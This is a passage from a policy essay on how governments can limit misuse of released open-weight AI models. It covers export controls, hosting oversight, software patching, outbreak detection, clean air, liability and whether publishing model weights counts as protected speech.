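Governments could make this worse by driving away the hosts that do keep records. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reported in September 2026 that the American debate included proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had called sanctions "on the table". If American companies stopped hosting these models, honest customers would lose a convenient service and some attackers would move to places where nobody monitors use. Liability for ignoring clear signs of an attack would give hosts a better incentive than liability for offering the model at all.

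### Chips and exports

Export controls can affect future models, but they can't retrieve a published file. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they still work "only at the right chokepoints". Chips are one because training a leading model takes so many of them. Restricting chip sales may delay the next open-weight model or make it less capable, but it won't stop a criminal from running one that has already been released on processors already in use.

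An American rule from January 2025 shows how hard it is to control weights instead. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of powerful closed models, but exempted published weights. A developer could therefore need permission to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to publish them for everyone. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticizes the exemption for leaving most open development outside the controls. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

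Removing the exemption would put open models under export controls. Just Security argues that this would force developers to check who downloads them, which would end open access and do little about misuse at home. A government could still use the controls to keep a domestic developer from publishing a new model, but they would not affect models from other countries or copies people already have.

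Chip controls still have some effect after a model is released. A country with fewer chips can run fewer copies of any model, including one it downloaded for free. This could limit a government that wants AI to monitor millions of people or run thousands of hacking operations, but it would hardly affect a small group that needs eight chips.

The law is also unclear about remote use. The June 2026 order against Anthropic treated access to a hosted model as an export. But Mayer Brown (2026) cites three Commerce Department opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department concluded that using cloud software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers the technology or source code. The pending Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate remote access. It could also help close a gap in the chip controls that lets foreign developers rent restricted chips without importing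 them.

According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the United States can bargain with China over technology controls or enforce its controls on chips and computing power more strictly, though something in between is more likely. Stricter enforcement could further delay the spread of dangerous models, but models already released would require other measures.

### Faster patches and safer code

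A software patch works no matter which AI model an attacker uses, but only after people install it. Verizon's 2025 data breach report found that organizations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in devices at the edge of their networks, such as firewalls, and fully fixed only about 54% of them. Attackers began exploiting the GitLab flaw of August 2026 about two days after its disclosure. A company that took 32 days to patch such a flaw would be exposed to attack for about a month.

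Automatic updates can shorten this period, especially for a school or clinic with no security staff. But they also make the software's maker a single point of failure, through a mistake, as at CrowdStrike, or an attack, as at AOMEI. A company can limit the damage from an accidental fault by updating 1% of machines first and the rest a few hours later. Digital signatures, which let a machine check where an update came from, protect against some tampering, but not if attackers steal the signing key.

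The Stimson Center also suggests watching computer systems for suspicious behavior. An unfamiliar program that starts copying thousands of patient records may be part of an attack, even if nobody knows how it got in. Monitoring can therefore catch attacks on flaws that have no patch, though false alarms take up staff time.

Other improvements prevent flaws from arising. Older programming languages such as C let a faulty program read or overwrite memory it should not touch, and attackers can often use this to take control of the computer. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors. Google reported in 2024 that the share of Android's security flaws caused by memory errors had fallen from 76% to 24% in about five years, as its programmers wrote more new code in safer languages. In the earlier flaw-and-patch model, memory-safe languages reduce *V*, the number of flaws available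 for anyone to find.

Programs written in memory-safe languages can still contain other mistakes, such as giving the wrong person access to a file. Replacing old code also takes years, and some industrial equipment will never get a new version. Poorer organizations need suppliers that provide safe default settings, install updates and replace equipment when support ends. Governments can pay for shared security teams and for the volunteers who maintain widely used software, and none of these measures requires deciding who may use an AI model.

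### Detecting outbreaks, cleaning air and making vaccines

Early detection is valuable because outbreaks can grow exponentially. If infections double every week, finding an outbreak two weeks earlier lets the response begin with a quarter as many infections. Health agencies can look for unusual illnesses in hospitals or genetic traces of pathogens in wastewater. They can do this without knowing whether anyone used AI or whether the outbreak was deliberate.

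The American biosecurity system has serious gaps. *Transforming American Biosecurity* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) calls it structurally incapable of detecting and responding to some kinds of biological threat. Border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedures for identifying it, according to *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* (Atanda, 2026). *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) discusses better monitoring together with attribution, emergency response and recovery. An attack also becomes less attractive if the attacker expects the outbreak to be small and investigators to trace it.

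Clean air and masks can protect people before scientists have identified a pathogen. In a well-mixed room, the concentration of airborne virus is roughly proportional to the rate at which people breathe it out, divided by the rate at which clean air enters. Increasing the supply of clean air from two room volumes an hour to six would cut the concentration by about two-thirds. Filters and ultraviolet lamps can have a similar effect without bringing in more outdoor air. They help less when people stand close together, and hardly at all against a disease that spreads through food or water.

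Imperfect measures can stop an outbreak when combined. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If cleaner air prevented half of these infections and masks prevented half of the rest, each person would infect 0.75 others on average, and the outbreak would shrink. The percentages are invented, and real effects depend on how many people wear masks and how well they fit. Reusable respirators for essential workers would also help keep hospitals, power stations and food supplies running.

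Vaccines take longer. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. The first volunteer received a dose in March, but American regulators authorized the first COVID-19 vaccine only in December, eleven months after the genome appeared. Most of this time went into testing and manufacturing, so faster design with AI would have saved little of it. Vaccine developers could also build on years of work on related viruses. New drugs can take many years, although doctors can sometimes use an existing drug much sooner.

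Vaccine developers and governments aim to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. If infections doubled weekly during that time, 100 cases would become about two million. Even if they met the goal, clean air, masks and isolation would still be necessary to save lives and to give people time to produce and distribute the vaccine.

### Prosecution and liability

Criminal law also still applies after a model is released. Breaking into a hospital's computers is illegal whether the attacker used GLM-5.3 or a hand-written program. The threat of prison can deter some people, but it does little to deter attackers who live beyond the reach of the police or do not expect to survive.

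Investigators first have to find the attacker, which De Gregorio considers difficult when someone runs an open-weight model privately. The attacker may still leave ordinary evidence, such as payments, network records or an order for laboratory materials. Better records of such activity can therefore help the police even when nobody can trace the model.

A court cannot recall a released model, but the risk of being sued for damages may make a developer more careful before releasing one. De Gregorio objects that broad duties of "reasonable care", such as those in California's failed SB 1047 bill, would burden open-weight developers more, since they cannot see or control what users do. He suggests limiting the liability of developers that test their models properly and release them responsibly.

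That is fairer than holding a developer responsible for every attack by a stranger. But publishing a dangerous model is a choice, and a developer that knows it will lose control of the model afterward has more reason to be careful. A court could ask whether the company tested for foreseeable misuse and what it did about the results. Even then, an American victim might struggle to collect damages from a Chinese laboratory, and no company could pay for a pandemic that killed millions.

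Companies other than the model's developer can also be liable. A software maker that ignored a known flaw or a DNA supplier that skipped its checks could owe damages no matter which model the attacker used. Once the model's weights are public, such companies often have more control over the cause of the harm than the developer does.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

A government could require a license to publish the weights of powerful models. In the United States, this might violate the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it occurs.

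The main precedents come from 1990s disputes over encryption. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, but the State Department refused permission. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts how a federal appeals panel ruled for Bernstein because programmers use source code to express scientific ideas to each other. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled. The opinion has no legal force, though other courts have often cited it. In 2001, another appeals court also found that the First Amendment covered a program for unlocking DVDs, but still upheld an order against distributing it.

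Rozenshtein thinks weights are mostly not speech. People can read source code, but even an expert can't read billions of weights and understand what they mean. The main purpose of weights is to make a computer do something. He borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a padlock. Taking one apart may be the best way to learn how it works, but that doesn't make every padlock a form of speech.

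The argument is strong for someone who publishes weights so that others can run the model, but weaker for a researcher who publishes them so that other scientists can study them. Rozenshtein rejects the comparison with scientific data because people mainly use weights to run models. He allows exceptions, such as a restriction that stops people from using a model at all, or a release that is itself a protest against regulation.

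Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects model weights, a question Trevino and Nikolich (2026) examine in *Securing the Weights*. A February 2026 ruling on designs for 3D-printed guns leaves both sides with an argument. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the court accepted that code can be protected speech, but found that the company had not shown its own code was expressive enough.

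*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for an answer. The Supreme Court required such protections for film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly, prove that the film was unprotected and go to court to make a ban last. A similar system for weights would need firm deadlines and evidence that a judge could examine. Examining the evidence might be difficult if it explained how to make a weapon, but a judge could review it in private.

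Licensing can only prevent a release. If the government loses in court and the developer then publishes the weights, the government cannot recall them by winning on appeal.

### The measures compared

In the table, "partly" means that a measure still works against some people who have an unrestricted model.

| Measure | What it can stop | Survives release? | Who must run it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
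| Account bans and request filters | Misuse of a closed model | No | Developer | Attackers can use a downloaded model |
| DNA synthesis screening | Dangerous DNA orders | Yes | Suppliers and government testers | Private buyers, old machines and disguised sequences |
| Checks by hosting and computing companies | Misuse on rented hardware, especially at large scale | Partly | Many companies | Private machines and careless foreign hosts |
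| Chip controls | Training of future models; very large-scale use | Partly | Governments and chip suppliers | Smuggling, remote rental and cheaper training |
| Licensing of weights | Publication of a new model | No | Government | Foreign developers and free-speech limits |
| Automatic patching | Attacks on known flaws | Yes | Software makers | Old equipment; faulty or malicious updates |
| Memory-safe code | A large class of software flaws | Yes | Any programmer | Old code and other kinds of error |
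| Outbreak detection | Unnoticed spread of disease | Yes | Health agencies and laboratories | Gaps in monitoring |
| Clean air and masks | Much airborne infection | Yes | Building owners and individuals | Patchy use; other routes of infection |
| Vaccines and drugs | Illness from particular pathogens | Yes | Manufacturers and regulators | Months or years of delay |
| Prosecution | Attackers who fear punishment | Yes | Police and courts | Difficulty of identifying them |
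| Developer liability | Careless releases | Mostly before release | Courts | Foreign developers and limited assets |

### Control at other bottlenecks

Several of the controls that still work after a model is released are centralized. DNA suppliers can refuse orders, cloud companies can refuse customers, and software makers can update millions of machines at once. As open-weight models spread, much of the possible control therefore moves to other bottlenecks.

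Placing controls outside the model may still reduce the power of the people in control. A DNA supplier can refuse a biologist's order, but it cannot decide what a journalist may ask a model. NIST can test screening software without reading anyone's conversations. A company that updates every hospital's computers has much broader power, and its customers need ways to inspect its work and switch to another company. Clean air, masks and memory-safe code need the least central control, which is why they fit Buterin's defensive program well.

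The remaining bottlenecks can disappear too. A laboratory with its own DNA synthesizer no longer needs to order from a supplier, just as someone with downloaded weights no longer needs a developer's service. If these machines become cheap before governments require built-in screening, screening by DNA suppliers will become less effective. Adding screening before companies sell the machines is much easier than finding and replacing them later.

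### Slow protection against many dangers

People who favor access control can object that resilience is slow and underfunded. Even the new DNA policy depends on funding that NIST may not get. 王 reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, warned that the agency has a great deal to do in a short time. *The Once and Future Fable 5* raises a related objection to optimism about cyber defense, arguing that defenders will need deliberate advantages and hard work because success "is not an outcome that happens for free".

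Supporters of resilience, including Narayanan and Kapoor, can reply that resilience works whatever the source of the attack. A patch stops both a criminal with a downloaded model and a spy with a stolen one. Hospital preparation and vaccine research also help against natural pandemics, as Gronvall emphasizes. These investments would be useful even if AI gave terrorists little help, while a restriction aimed only at AI would achieve almost nothing in that case.

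This is a good reason to spend more on resilience, but vaccine factories and safer software are still years from completion. In the earlier exposure formula, a short delay leaves most of a long preparation period uncovered. Governments can reduce that exposure by starting with protections that already exist, such as respirators and air filters, which they can buy now.
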